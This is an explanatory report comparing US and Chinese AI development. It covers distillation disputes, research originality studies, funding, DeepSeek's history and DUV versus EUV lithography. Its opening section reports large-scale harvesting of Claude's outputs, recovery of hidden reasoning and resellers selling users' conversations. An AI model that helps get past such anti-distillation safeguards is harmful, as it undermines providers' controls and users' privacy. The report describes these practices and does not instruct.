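Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. A laboratory sends the competitor's model many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model's reasoning is visible, the weaker one can learn the steps as well as the answers.

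Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026, according to ChinaTalk, it said Chinese companies had harvested Claude's outputs through about 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding. In September Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and reported that Xiaomi, a phone maker that also develops models, had collected its customers' coding sessions.

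Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware, which does not name them. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may have collected millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own work. Anthropic's counts of exchanges do not measure how much a model improved. They also come from its own records, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. But the anonymous source who blamed part of GLM-5.5's delay on American safeguards against distillation implied that Zhipu had been relying on it.

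The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much distillation narrows the gap. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI observed. The estimate is based on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its own R1 model. It is also hard to separate the effect of distillation from that of other ways to learn from a leader, such as reading American papers, hearing about promising methods and buying training data more cheaply a few months later.

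American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass collection of their outputs. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data collected by 90 to 99 per cent. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Despite these measures, resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because the customer has to see the code and the model's actions, and can run tests to find out which answers were good.

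Coding is also where Chinese models come closest to American ones, which fits the idea that distillation matters a lot. It doesn't prove it, because automatic tests make it easier for any laboratory to train a coding model on its own. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi's poor results in hacking. That would make sense if American safeguards had left few hacking answers to copy.

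If the new defences against distillation hold, the lag should grow. But the American rule on overseas computing arrived at nearly the same time and could also lengthen the lag, so it will be hard to tell how much distillation had helped.

When a laboratory keeps its lag short by copying, the lag is weak evidence of its ability to do independent research. Suppose that two laboratories are both seven months behind on every index, but one developed its methods alone and the other would be 13 months behind without the leader's outputs. If the leader stopped releasing models, the second laboratory would slow down, while the first could carry on much as before. ChinaTalk uses a similar argument to suggest that Chinese progress would slow if American companies held back their releases. A laboratory that copies can still do original work. For example, it can start from a competitor's answers and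 then improve its model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and is trained to favor the ones that succeed.

### Who introduced the main approaches?

The history of the field gives a better idea of the research gap. Five approaches have done much to shape language models and the agents built on them since 2017:

| Year | Approach | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The transformer | Google |
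| 2017 | Training on human preferences, which later helped turn raw models into assistants | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| 2018–2020 | Large-scale pretraining, from GPT to GPT-3 | OpenAI |
| 2022 | ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools | Princeton University and Google |
| 2024 | Reinforcement learning for long reasoning, in o1 | OpenAI |

None of them came from a Chinese laboratory, though not all came from American ones, since DeepMind is a British laboratory that Google owns. The list is short and was made with hindsight, so it is weak evidence about who will come up with the next one.

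DeepSeek came closest with R1 in January 2025. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown that o1 could reason at length but had kept the method secret. DeepSeek found a method that worked and published it, along with an experiment in which reinforcement learning produced long reasoning without worked examples to imitate. That took real research, though DeepSeek already knew the goal was possible. In 2024 it had also introduced GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Laboratories outside China have adopted both. ChinaTalk praises such Chinese innovations, especially in efficiency, but considers American ones far more numerous.

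Crediting ideas to countries is awkward. ReAct's first author, Yao Shunyu, is at Tencent now but was then at Princeton. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China's shortage of new paradigms therefore cannot come from a lack of people able to invent them. Whether its laboratories give such people enough freedom is a separate question.

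### What papers and citations show

China leads the United States in AI publications and patents, with 23.2 per cent of the world's publications and 69.7 per cent of its patents, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) puts China's share of top papers at 41 per cent, and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* reports that China also leads in citations. But later patents cite American patents more often than Chinese ones, and the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30.

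These numbers show that China has a large and capable research community, and they make it hard to argue that Chinese researchers only copy. They are much less useful for identifying who invents paradigms. In a publication count, the paper that introduced the transformer counts the same as one that makes a minor improvement to it. Citation counts partly correct for this, but citations take years to build up, and useful datasets, surveys and popular open-weight models also attract many of them.

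Counts also leave out research that companies keep secret. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford counted for 2025, developers released 80 without their training code, according to Fudan University. OpenAI never published the full method behind o1, although the model changed the direction of the field. As American laboratories publish less and Chinese ones continue to describe their models in detail, China's share of the literature can rise without a change in who makes the discoveries.

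Publication counts can also shift quickly for other reasons. In research on responsible AI, which includes safety and bias, American institutions had 788 papers in 2024 and Chinese ones had 322, but China was ahead a year later. CIW attributes this to a change in what Chinese institutions choose to study, which seems more likely than a sudden change in ability.

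## Do Chinese AI laboratories take fewer research risks?

Chinese laboratories probably put less of their effort into unproven ideas than the leading American ones, but it is much less clear that Chinese researchers are more cautious by nature. Studies of scientific papers have produced conflicting results on whether Chinese work is less original, and a shortage of money and compute would make even bold researchers take fewer risks.

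### The claim

At the January panel, Yao Shunyu said that researchers in China still prefer safe problems. Pretraining is very hard, but everyone knows it works, so Chinese teams expect to master it within months. Nobody yet knows how, or even whether, a model can be given long-term memory or keep learning after its release (continual learning). According to Geopolitechs, Yao said such unproven areas attract far less investment.

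Yao also thought that Chinese laboratories care too much about leaderboards. A team that wants a higher ranking works on whatever the existing tests measure, and a new approach may not raise those scores at first. He named DeepSeek as an exception, because it asks what the right thing to do is and how a model feels in real use. Staff at other laboratories seem to watch rankings closely. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* cites one employee who said that their laboratory judged new models by Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, since people did not trust Chinese benchmarks.

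Lin Junyang blamed investors more than researchers. He said many rich Americans put money into early electric cars despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents, and he believed that rich people in China would have chosen something safer. But he saw more appetite for risk among younger colleagues, and Tang Jie agreed that people born in the 1990s and 2000s dare to try very risky work. Tang thought the state could help by giving them more time for it. In ChinaTalk's translation, Tang's example was Lin, who was still busy delivering products.

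Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had made a broader argument in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said Chinese companies were in the habit of leaving technological innovation to others and making money from applications, a habit he thought they could break. In his account, they had treated Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as something that fell from the sky every 18 months, and were now treating scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more compute and data, the same way. Western-led communities had worked for generations to produce this progress, and Liang thought that a richer China should start contributing to it.

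Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, a foreign visitor's account from 2026, similarly describes the Chinese laboratories as ideal fast followers. It describes teams with many students among their core staff and less ego than American teams, where people will do dull work that improves the final model and drop their own idea if it does not fit. These qualities help in refining a known approach. They might be less useful for defending an odd idea that nobody else believes in, though the article does not test this.

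Yao himself was careful about national generalisations. He said that American laboratories may differ more from one another than they do from Chinese ones.

### Studies of novelty

Several teams have tried to measure originality across whole countries. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, did so by looking at which journals a paper cites together. A paper that cites two journals that seldom appear in the same reference list is probably combining ideas from separate fields. To find unusual pairs, they compared how often each pair actually appeared with how often it appeared when citations were randomly shuffled. They counted a paper as novel if at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance, and counted a novel paper as atypical if the rest of its references were highly conventional. Atypical papers are worth tracking because they more often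 become highly cited.

China published 8.69 per cent of the world's papers between 1990 and 2019, but 9.01 per cent of the novel ones and 11.39 per cent of the atypical ones. Dividing its share of each group by its share of all papers gives 1.04 for novelty and 1.31 for atypicality, compared with 1.01 and 1.07 for the United States. By this test Chinese scientists were, if anything, slightly more willing to take risks, though the difference in novelty is tiny. China's surplus of atypical papers came from only three disciplines, one of which was computer science. But the study left out conference papers, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

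Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026), in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, asked what happened after publication. They called a paper prescient if its combination of ideas was surprising when it came out but had become ordinary two years later. To measure surprise, they trained a model that gives each keyword *i* a probability θᵢₖ of belonging to topic *k*, and then calculated

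surprise = −log Σₖ Πᵢ θᵢₖ.

A paper's surprise score is the negative natural logarithm of the chance that all its keywords belong to the same topic, so an unlikely combination gets a high score. Prescience is the fall in that score over two years. If the chance rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, for example, surprise falls from 13.8 to 4.6 and the paper's prescience is 9.2. A second version of the measure uses the journals a paper cites instead of its keywords, which shows whether it draws on unusual combinations of disciplines.

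China now produces the largest share of papers with prescient keywords, mainly because it publishes so many papers. The proportion of its own papers that are prescient is somewhat below that of Western countries for keywords and far below it for disciplines. In AI and machine learning, the United States is still ahead in prescience. China is strong at spotting areas that are already starting to grow, which takes good judgement as well as many scientists. Chinese scientists appear in nearly three times as many emerging areas as American scientists, with four times as many people in each. This is close to what Yao described.

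The two studies may both be right. Chinese papers could make unusual combinations as often as American ones, while other scientists take up fewer of the Chinese combinations. The Chinese ideas might have been worse, but Lockhart and colleagues suggest that a strange idea could also be more likely to start a trend if it comes from a prestigious country or university. Their two-year window is also short for a new paradigm to catch on. Modern reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, drew on decades-old ideas.

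Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached a more favourable conclusion for China from about 45 million publications. They measured how far a new paper displaces an older one that it cites. If *a* later papers cite only the new paper, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only the old one, the score is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*). With 60, 20 and 20 papers, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of the later papers cite only the new one. On average, Chinese papers now displace the work they cite almost as much as Western papers do. Later papers still displace Chinese work more readily than Western work, but that gap is narrowing too.

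Lockhart and colleagues found the opposite trend with a related index. In their data, the share of Chinese papers that rank among the most disruptive has been falling. They looked only at the top 5 per cent in each field and at citations within five years, whereas Deng and colleagues averaged over every link, so the trends can differ even if neither team made a mistake. Possible national bias is not much help in choosing between the studies, because Chinese public bodies funded Deng and colleagues and the American military helped to fund Lockhart and colleagues.

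Some confident statements about Chinese AI papers are based on much less evidence. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) says that they "still showcase incremental innovations", but cites a report from 2018 and an analysis of journals from 2017, before DeepSeek existed.

Together, these studies modestly support the idea that Chinese science is better at developing new directions than at starting them, but they provide little evidence that Chinese scientists avoid unusual work. They mostly cover universities and institutes, not company laboratories.

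### How much money is available for risky work?

The funding gap is large. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Hindustan Times, calculated that Chinese technology companies had been investing less than a fifth as much as their American counterparts. The gap in the Jefferies figure is probably smaller because it includes what established companies such as Alibaba spend themselves.

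CIW warns that the 23-to-1 ratio is difficult to interpret because of China's guidance funds, which governments use to steer capital into chosen industries. In the first half of 2026, nearly half of all equity investment in China went into AI, and most of that came from government-backed funds, according to an association of state-owned companies. China is therefore devoting much of its available capital to AI, but the total is still much smaller than in the United States.

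Foreign investors have done little to fill the funding gap. ChinaTalk's article *DeepSeek V4* estimates that Gulf investors put about $100 million into Zhipu and MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor whose $20 million helped start Alibaba, has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI.

Zhipu had raised about $1.25 billion by mid-2025. Its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 raised roughly another $560 million, and MiniMax listed there the same month. All the money Zhipu had raised would have covered less than half of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing, even excluding final training runs.

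Hiring suggests that money affects what laboratories attempt. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that DeepSeek and Moonshot recruited mainly for language models and products built on them, while ByteDance and Alibaba, which have large existing businesses, were also hiring for robotics and wearable devices. Wu and colleagues think that big companies have more room for large research bets. However, hiring in more fields does not necessarily mean taking more research risk, since a company can enter robotics by copying. Zhipu's new X-Lab, which works on new model architectures and other untested directions, is a better sign of exploration.

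Tencent can also take its time. In June, a Tencent executive asked Yao whether the company was slow in AI. Yao replied that AI was a long-term game and that he did not expect today's leaders to stay ahead for ever (GMT8 Press, 2026).

### DeepSeek's gamble

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had co-founded, so it could start without outside investors. It developed its own model architectures instead of adopting the one behind Meta's Llama models. After R1 made it famous in early 2025, Liang kept his staff on research and did not build a large consumer business.

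DeepSeek struggled over the next 15 months, according to ChinaTalk, which draws on the Chinese news outlets 36Kr and The Paper. In mid-2025 a training run failed while the company was adapting to different chips and its staff were disagreeing about the direction of training. V4 came out late, in April 2026, and handled only text, mainly because DeepSeek lacked the compute and cash to train a model that could also generate images. Core researchers left for Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. Meanwhile, ByteDance's Doubao became China's most-downloaded chatbot, and Zhipu and MiniMax went public.

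At least two gambles besides original research caused much of DeepSeek's trouble. It moved from Nvidia to Huawei chips, which ChinaTalk thinks probably caused the failed run. ChinaTalk says that DeepSeek felt more pressure than any other laboratory to prove that Chinese chips could do the job. DeepSeek also did without a serious source of revenue, whereas OpenAI explores new ideas while selling a popular chatbot. DeepSeek's troubles are therefore better evidence that it is risky to lack income than that it is risky to do original research.

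By April 2026 DeepSeek needed money to build larger models and keep its staff. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already refused to give one large company a 20 per cent stake, according to 36Kr's sources. The first outside round raised 50 billion yuan (more than $7 billion), 40 per cent of it from Liang himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top backers besides Liang.

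Liang did not promise these investors quick profits. A leaked transcript of their four-hour meeting circulated in July, and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays a state-owned outlet's account of it. He told them that long-term work on artificial general intelligence came first and that the best models would probably stay open. He also said DeepSeek was not pursuing consumer traffic or business revenue, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026).

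In November DeepSeek raised roughly 100 billion yuan more (about $14 billion) at a valuation of $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*. That is more than Stanford HAI counted for all private AI investment in China in 2025. Liang still owns 67.4 per cent of the company, so outside shareholders cannot easily force him to change course. Some of the new money came from state-controlled companies. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists China Mobile, China Telecom and SMIC among the shareholders.

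These rounds count against Lin's view that wealthy people in China back only safe ventures, since at least five billionaires besides Liang hold personal stakes in DeepSeek. But by 2026 DeepSeek was famous and had a record of success, and it is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Liang's hedge fund provided the money during the years when nobody knew whether the research would work, and few Chinese researchers with an unproven idea have that kind of funding.

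### Culture, time, money or compute?

Many researchers of Chinese origin do leading work in the United States, which is evidence against a purely cultural explanation. If upbringing made people avoid open problems, it should hold them back there too. The comparison is imperfect because people who emigrate may be bolder than those who stay, but it is a reason to look at how universities and companies treat their staff. Some technical leaders told Interconnects that a more ambitious research culture would require redesigning education and incentives, which they did not expect soon.

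Yao suggested that China had simply started later. He said that OpenAI began "these things" in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, and that a laboratory needs time to build a shared understanding of what is worth trying. His dates seem too late, since OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. In 2019, Tang's laboratory stopped its successful work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs and moved everyone to large models. That was a risk three years before ChatGPT, though OpenAI had already shown the direction.

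The broader point about experience is more convincing. Wu and colleagues found that technical jobs at Chinese laboratories required an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones. The Chinese average was 3.4 among advertisements that gave a figure. Young staff may have fewer fixed ideas, as Interconnects argues, but they have also seen fewer projects fail and may find it harder to judge which failed projects are worth trying again.

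Scarce compute can make a laboratory more cautious even if its researchers are just as willing to take risks. Suppose that each test of a radical idea has a 5 per cent chance of success. A laboratory with enough compute for 20 such tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), while one with enough for only two has a chance of about 10 per cent. It would be sensible for the second laboratory to use its compute to improve something that already works. Lin's team may not have had enough for even two tests, because most of its compute was already committed to products.

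Scarce compute cannot explain everything, though. Lockhart and colleagues also found low rates of prescience in Japan and South Korea, which do not face American chip controls. Their data also cover many sciences that need few AI chips. If their measure is sound, something about research institutions, training or international prestige must also matter.

DeepSeek's research choices may soon help show whether money or compute has limited it more. It now has plenty of money but still cannot buy the best chips freely. If it broadens its research in 2027 to problems such as continual learning, lack of capital was probably the main obstacle. If its research stays narrow, lack of compute becomes a more likely explanation, although pressure before a stock-market listing could also keep it narrow.

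The American rule on overseas computing could provide another test. Triolo expects it to hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than some of their rivals. If compute limits exploration, these two companies should cut their riskiest projects first. The best evidence on culture would come from following researchers who move between countries and seeing whether their choice of problems changes.

Outsiders would need better data for any of these tests. Even Zhipu's and MiniMax's filings do not distinguish experiments with new paradigms from small refinements. A list of abandoned projects would be even more useful, but companies have little reason to publish one.

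### What policy has tried

Beijing has mostly tried to supply money and make it easier to start companies. In 2018 it cleared the way for researchers at state universities and institutes to found businesses, and Tang spun Zhipu out of Tsinghua the next year. It has since backed developers through a national fund and relaxed its rules so that start-ups can go public sooner. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records the announcement in 2025 of a $138 billion state-backed fund. That total does not show how much will reach AI laboratories, or whether the fund's managers will accept failed projects.

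Local governments help too, but visitors have found it hard to say how much. Interconnects reports that districts of Beijing compete to attract technology companies, and that its visitors heard many mentions of official help but saw no sign that national leaders influenced technical decisions. ChinaTalk considers the state far more interested in hardware, so it doubts that the state will spend billions on open models.

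Universities may offer a cheaper way to support exploration. Tang recalled that a couple of years earlier, many Tsinghua professors had no GPUs, while companies had tens of thousands. By early 2026, he put the gap at around ten to one. He said professors in both countries were working on new architectures and continual learning. Professors do not have to ship products, so giving universities more compute would also meet part of Tang's request for time.

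Lockhart and colleagues recommend long-term funding for curiosity-driven work, more hiring across disciplines, and evaluations that do not penalise surprising results. This would considerably change a system that is very good at concentrating people and money on a promising field. They argue that curiosity-driven work and this kind of concentration compete for the same resources, and that organising a country to pursue one can weaken the conditions for the other.

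## Why does advanced chipmaking depend on lithography machines?

Yao Shunyu said in January that China might need a breakthrough in lithography as well as bolder research. Lithography determines how small a chip's transistors and wires can be. Chinese foundries rely on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is 14 times that of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light TSMC uses for its finest features. Because of this longer wavelength, SMIC has to print its finest circuits in several passes.

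### How a factory makes one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wires that connect them above. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The factory makes each of them in much the same way, as Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes:

1. Deposit: a machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor.
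2. Coat: another machine spreads a light-sensitive material called photoresist over the film.
3. Expose: the lithography machine projects the pattern from a plate called a mask onto the resist. In the most common type of resist, light makes the exposed parts soluble.
4. Develop: a chemical washes the soluble parts away and leaves openings.
5. Etch: gases or liquids eat away the film beneath the openings, while the remaining resist protects the rest.
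6. Inspect: instruments check the widths and positions of the new features and look for defects, so that engineers can adjust the machines or scrap a bad wafer early.

The factory then strips off the leftover resist and starts on the next layer. To make the transistors, it also fires ions into the silicon to change how well the silicon conducts electricity.

The lithography machine prints the pattern on the wafer one small field at a time, in almost 100 places, according to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*. A field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so a die printed this way can be no larger than about 8.6 square centimetres. This is one reason designers join two dies in one accelerator.

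### The resolution formula

Engineers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers nearly everything else, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the light. Chipmakers can lower k₁, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. A value of 0.28 is hard to reach but realistic.

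| Machine | Calculation | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 | about 40 nm |
| EUV | 0.28 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 | about 11.5 nm |

Immersion machines get their high aperture from a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water, the aperture could not exceed 1, as ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* explains. The same 193-nanometre light could then print features no smaller than 54 nanometres.

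The calculation closely matches real DUV machines. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists a resolution of 40 nanometres, or 38 with lighting suited to lines running in one direction. The machine's physical limit is only slightly lower, at 36 nanometres. A Chinese copy of the best DUV machine would therefore help SMIC replace imports but would not print noticeably finer lines than the machines SMIC already has.

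The EUV figure is somewhat optimistic. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose of light contains far fewer photons, and chance has a larger effect on where the resist reacts. *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* (2017) reports that this randomness was the main cause of local variation in the features that EUV printed in experiments at imec, a Belgian research centre. ASML's newest EUV machines, known as High-NA, raise the aperture to 0.55, which lowers the calculated half-pitch to about 7 nanometres.

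### How DUV prints finer lines than its limit

Factories can get around this limit by printing in several passes, which is called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, they print and etch every other line, then print and etch the lines in between. The spacing between lines then depends on how precisely the machine positions the second mask.

Self-aligned patterning avoids that problem. The factory prints lines with a half-pitch of 40 nanometres and deposits a film over their tops and sides. It then etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides. When the factory dissolves the original lines, two thin walls of film remain in place of each one. These walls form twice as many lines, with a half-pitch of 20 nanometres. If the factory repeats the process on the walls, the half-pitch falls to 10 nanometres. Both versions need only one exposure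 for the lines.

SMIC uses this method heavily. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes without EUV on its most advanced process, N+3. They measured the full pitch of each part. On that scale, the limit is about 80 nanometres for a single DUV exposure, 40 for double patterning and 20 for quadruple patterning.

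| Part of the chip | Pitch | What DUV needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | quadruple patterning |
| Next two wiring layers | 38 and 40 nm | double patterning |
| Fourth wiring layer | 44 nm | double patterning |
| Higher wiring layers | 80 nm and more | one exposure |

The last two rows follow from the formula, while the others are Ahmad and Wagner's interpretation of the chip's structure. Most of the wiring layers don't need EUV. The few at the bottom are hard to make without it, and they largely determine how many transistors fit on the chip.

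### What the extra passes cost

Self-aligned patterning produces only long parallel lines, which the factory has to cut into separate wires. The cuts are also too fine to print in one DUV exposure. For a wiring layer with a pitch of 32 nanometres, almost the same as SMIC's finest pitch, imec's DUV-only method used one exposure for the lines and three more for the cuts. EUV could in principle print the whole layer in one exposure.

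ASML's immersion DUV machine handles up to 295 wafers an hour, but with four exposures per wafer it would finish this layer on only about 74. An EUV machine, the NXE:3800E, handles 230, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. A factory would therefore need about three DUV machines to match one EUV machine on this layer, plus more equipment for the additional etching and deposition.

ASML, which sells EUV machines, counted 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip with immersion DUV and nine with EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's article *7nm Lithography Choices*, from about 2016. The comparison overstates EUV's advantage because chipmakers planned to use EUV for only some layers. Intel's lithography director said at the time that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three DUV masks, along with other steps, to justify its cost.

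The cost difference was smaller than these counts suggest. In 2017 imec expected to save 20 per cent by using EUV for the cuts and for the vertical connections between layers, and another 3 per cent by also printing the lines with EUV. EUV machines have since become much faster, so the saving is probably larger now. But it was never large enough to rule out DUV for a company with no alternative.

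Alignment is a harder problem. A cut in the wrong place can break a neighbouring wire or leave two wires joined. An error of one nanometre can change a chip's electrical behaviour, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow*. An engineer quoted in the article put the tolerances at about 1.5 nanometres for a feature's width and 2 nanometres for its position. When 15 masks contribute to a set of connected wires, small errors can add up in ways that are hard to predict.

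The gaps between self-aligned lines can also alternate between wide and narrow if the film on the lines' sides is slightly too thick or the etching slightly uneven. Ahmad and Wagner found a similar pattern in SMIC's lowest wiring layer, where the thin wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres wide. The chip still works, but the unevenness leaves less room for other errors.

### How defects reduce the number of good chips

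Every additional step is another chance for a dust particle or a misplaced cut to ruin a die. A simple formula for the yield is

Y = exp(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula assumes that defects fall at random.

An accelerator die might measure 6.5 square centimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has enough area for 108 of these dies, but only about 82 are complete because the round edge cuts off the rest. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 52 per cent of the complete dies work, giving about 43 good chips. With 0.25 defects per square centimetre, 20 per cent work, giving about 16. If the two wafers cost the same to process, each good chip from the second costs 2.7 times as much.

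Multiple patterning can reduce the number of good chips per wafer even if every step is very clean. Suppose that a DUV process needs 25 more passes than an EUV process and that each adds 0.004 defects per square centimetre, or 0.1 in total. A factory that would have made 43 good chips per wafer would then make about 22.

Huawei later moved to smaller dies of about 4 square centimetres. A wafer would hold about 143 of them, and the same formula predicts that 53 would work at 0.25 defects per square centimetre. That is twice as much working silicon per wafer as with the larger die, but each accelerator has less silicon unless Huawei joins more dies together.

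Real yields are often better than the formula implies. Defects tend to cluster, so several may fall on the same die and leave others intact. Chipmakers also include spare circuits, or switch off a faulty part and sell the chip with slightly less computing power. Accelerators suit this approach because they contain many copies of the same small unit.

### Why EUV machines are hard to copy

Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air. To build EUV machines, a company that can already build DUV machines therefore has to develop a new light source and new optics, and put the whole light path in a vacuum.

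ASML makes EUV light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second. Each droplet flattens, then explodes into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and emits the light, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The German company TRUMPF supplies the laser system, which amplifies a pulse more than 10,000 times in five stages. The newest version of the system has over 450,000 parts and weighs more than 20 tons, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*.

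Producing enough EUV light this way for a factory is much harder than producing a little. ASML's first prototype, released in 2010, produced one watt. Its machines reached 250 watts only in 2018, which let them expose 125 wafers an hour and allowed customers to begin volume production. The most powerful source in industrial use now produces 600 watts, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. Judging by this history, a prototype that can print a test pattern may come many years before a machine that a factory can use.

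Much of the light never reaches the wafer. EUV machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and even a very good mirror absorbs roughly 30 per cent of the EUV light that hits it. After ten reflections, less than 3 per cent would be left. Each of ASML's mirrors has more than 100 layers, and its surface is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom, so if the mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall.

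The moving parts are also hard to build. The mask and the table holding the wafer move in opposite directions and must stay synchronised to the nanometre. ASML's wafer tables float on magnets and accelerate at up to seven times the acceleration of gravity. Sensors measure their position 20,000 times a second to about 60 picometres, less than the width of a silicon atom. Advanced DUV machines need similar precision, so a company that learned to build them would also have solved part of the EUV problem.

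ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers for about 80 per cent of the materials in its products, and the German company ZEISS has supplied its optics since the late 1980s. A rival would need its own equivalents of ZEISS and TRUMPF, or would have to persuade such firms to sell to it. It would also need resists and masks suited to EUV light, which other companies spent years developing while ASML improved the machine.

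### The other tools a factory needs

Multiple patterning moves much of the difficulty from lithography to deposition and etching. In self-aligned patterning, the thickness of the deposited film sets the width of the final line, so an uneven film spoils the pattern no matter how good the exposure was. *Advanced Patterning*, from the American toolmaker Applied Materials, describes a significant rise in the number of deposition and etching steps. A factory without EUV therefore depends more than others on excellent deposition and etching machines.

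Advanced chipmaking also needs tools for implanting ions and for polishing each layer flat before the next one goes on, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning EUV Vs. High-NA EUV*. Inspection becomes more important as the number of patterning passes grows, because engineers must find out which pass caused a fault. If they discover the fault only when the finished chip fails, weeks of production may have the same problem.

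High-bandwidth memory requires another set of machines. A memory maker etches deep holes through each die, fills them with metal to carry signals, grinds the silicon thin and bonds the dies into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98 per cent chance of success, 78 per cent of the stacks work. At 87 per cent per layer, only 19 per cent do, close to the one-fifth that Mint reported for CXMT.

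All these machines need spare parts and regular attention. ASML runs customer support around the clock, with engineers at the factory and specialists who study the machine's data remotely. Its lithography systems produce data from more than 100,000 sensors and moving elements, and the company says newer systems such as EUV still depend heavily on human expertise. If a factory lost this support, its machines would probably drift out of adjustment and spend longer idle after each fault, rather than all stopping at once. A machine that runs 70 per cent of the time instead of 90 produces 22 per cent less, even if the quality of its work stays the same.

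### What DUV can and cannot do

A factory with only DUV machines can make chips of the 7-nanometre class and somewhat more advanced ones, but at higher cost and in lower volume than a factory that also has EUV. ("7-nanometre" names a generation of processes, not the measured size of a feature.) TSMC made its original 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so the method can work commercially.

SMIC's N+3 process has 113 million transistors per square millimetre by Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that uses some EUV. SMIC needed quadruple patterning in its wiring to reach that density, whereas N6 needed only double patterning. N+3 is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*.

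A chip's speed and power use also matter, as well as its density. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's low-power processor cores was 20 per cent faster than Huawei's best core in integer calculations and used 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better core designs, but Apple also has access to TSMC's newer processes, which let a chip run faster on the same power. An AI data centre with inefficient chips needs more electricity and cooling for the same computation.

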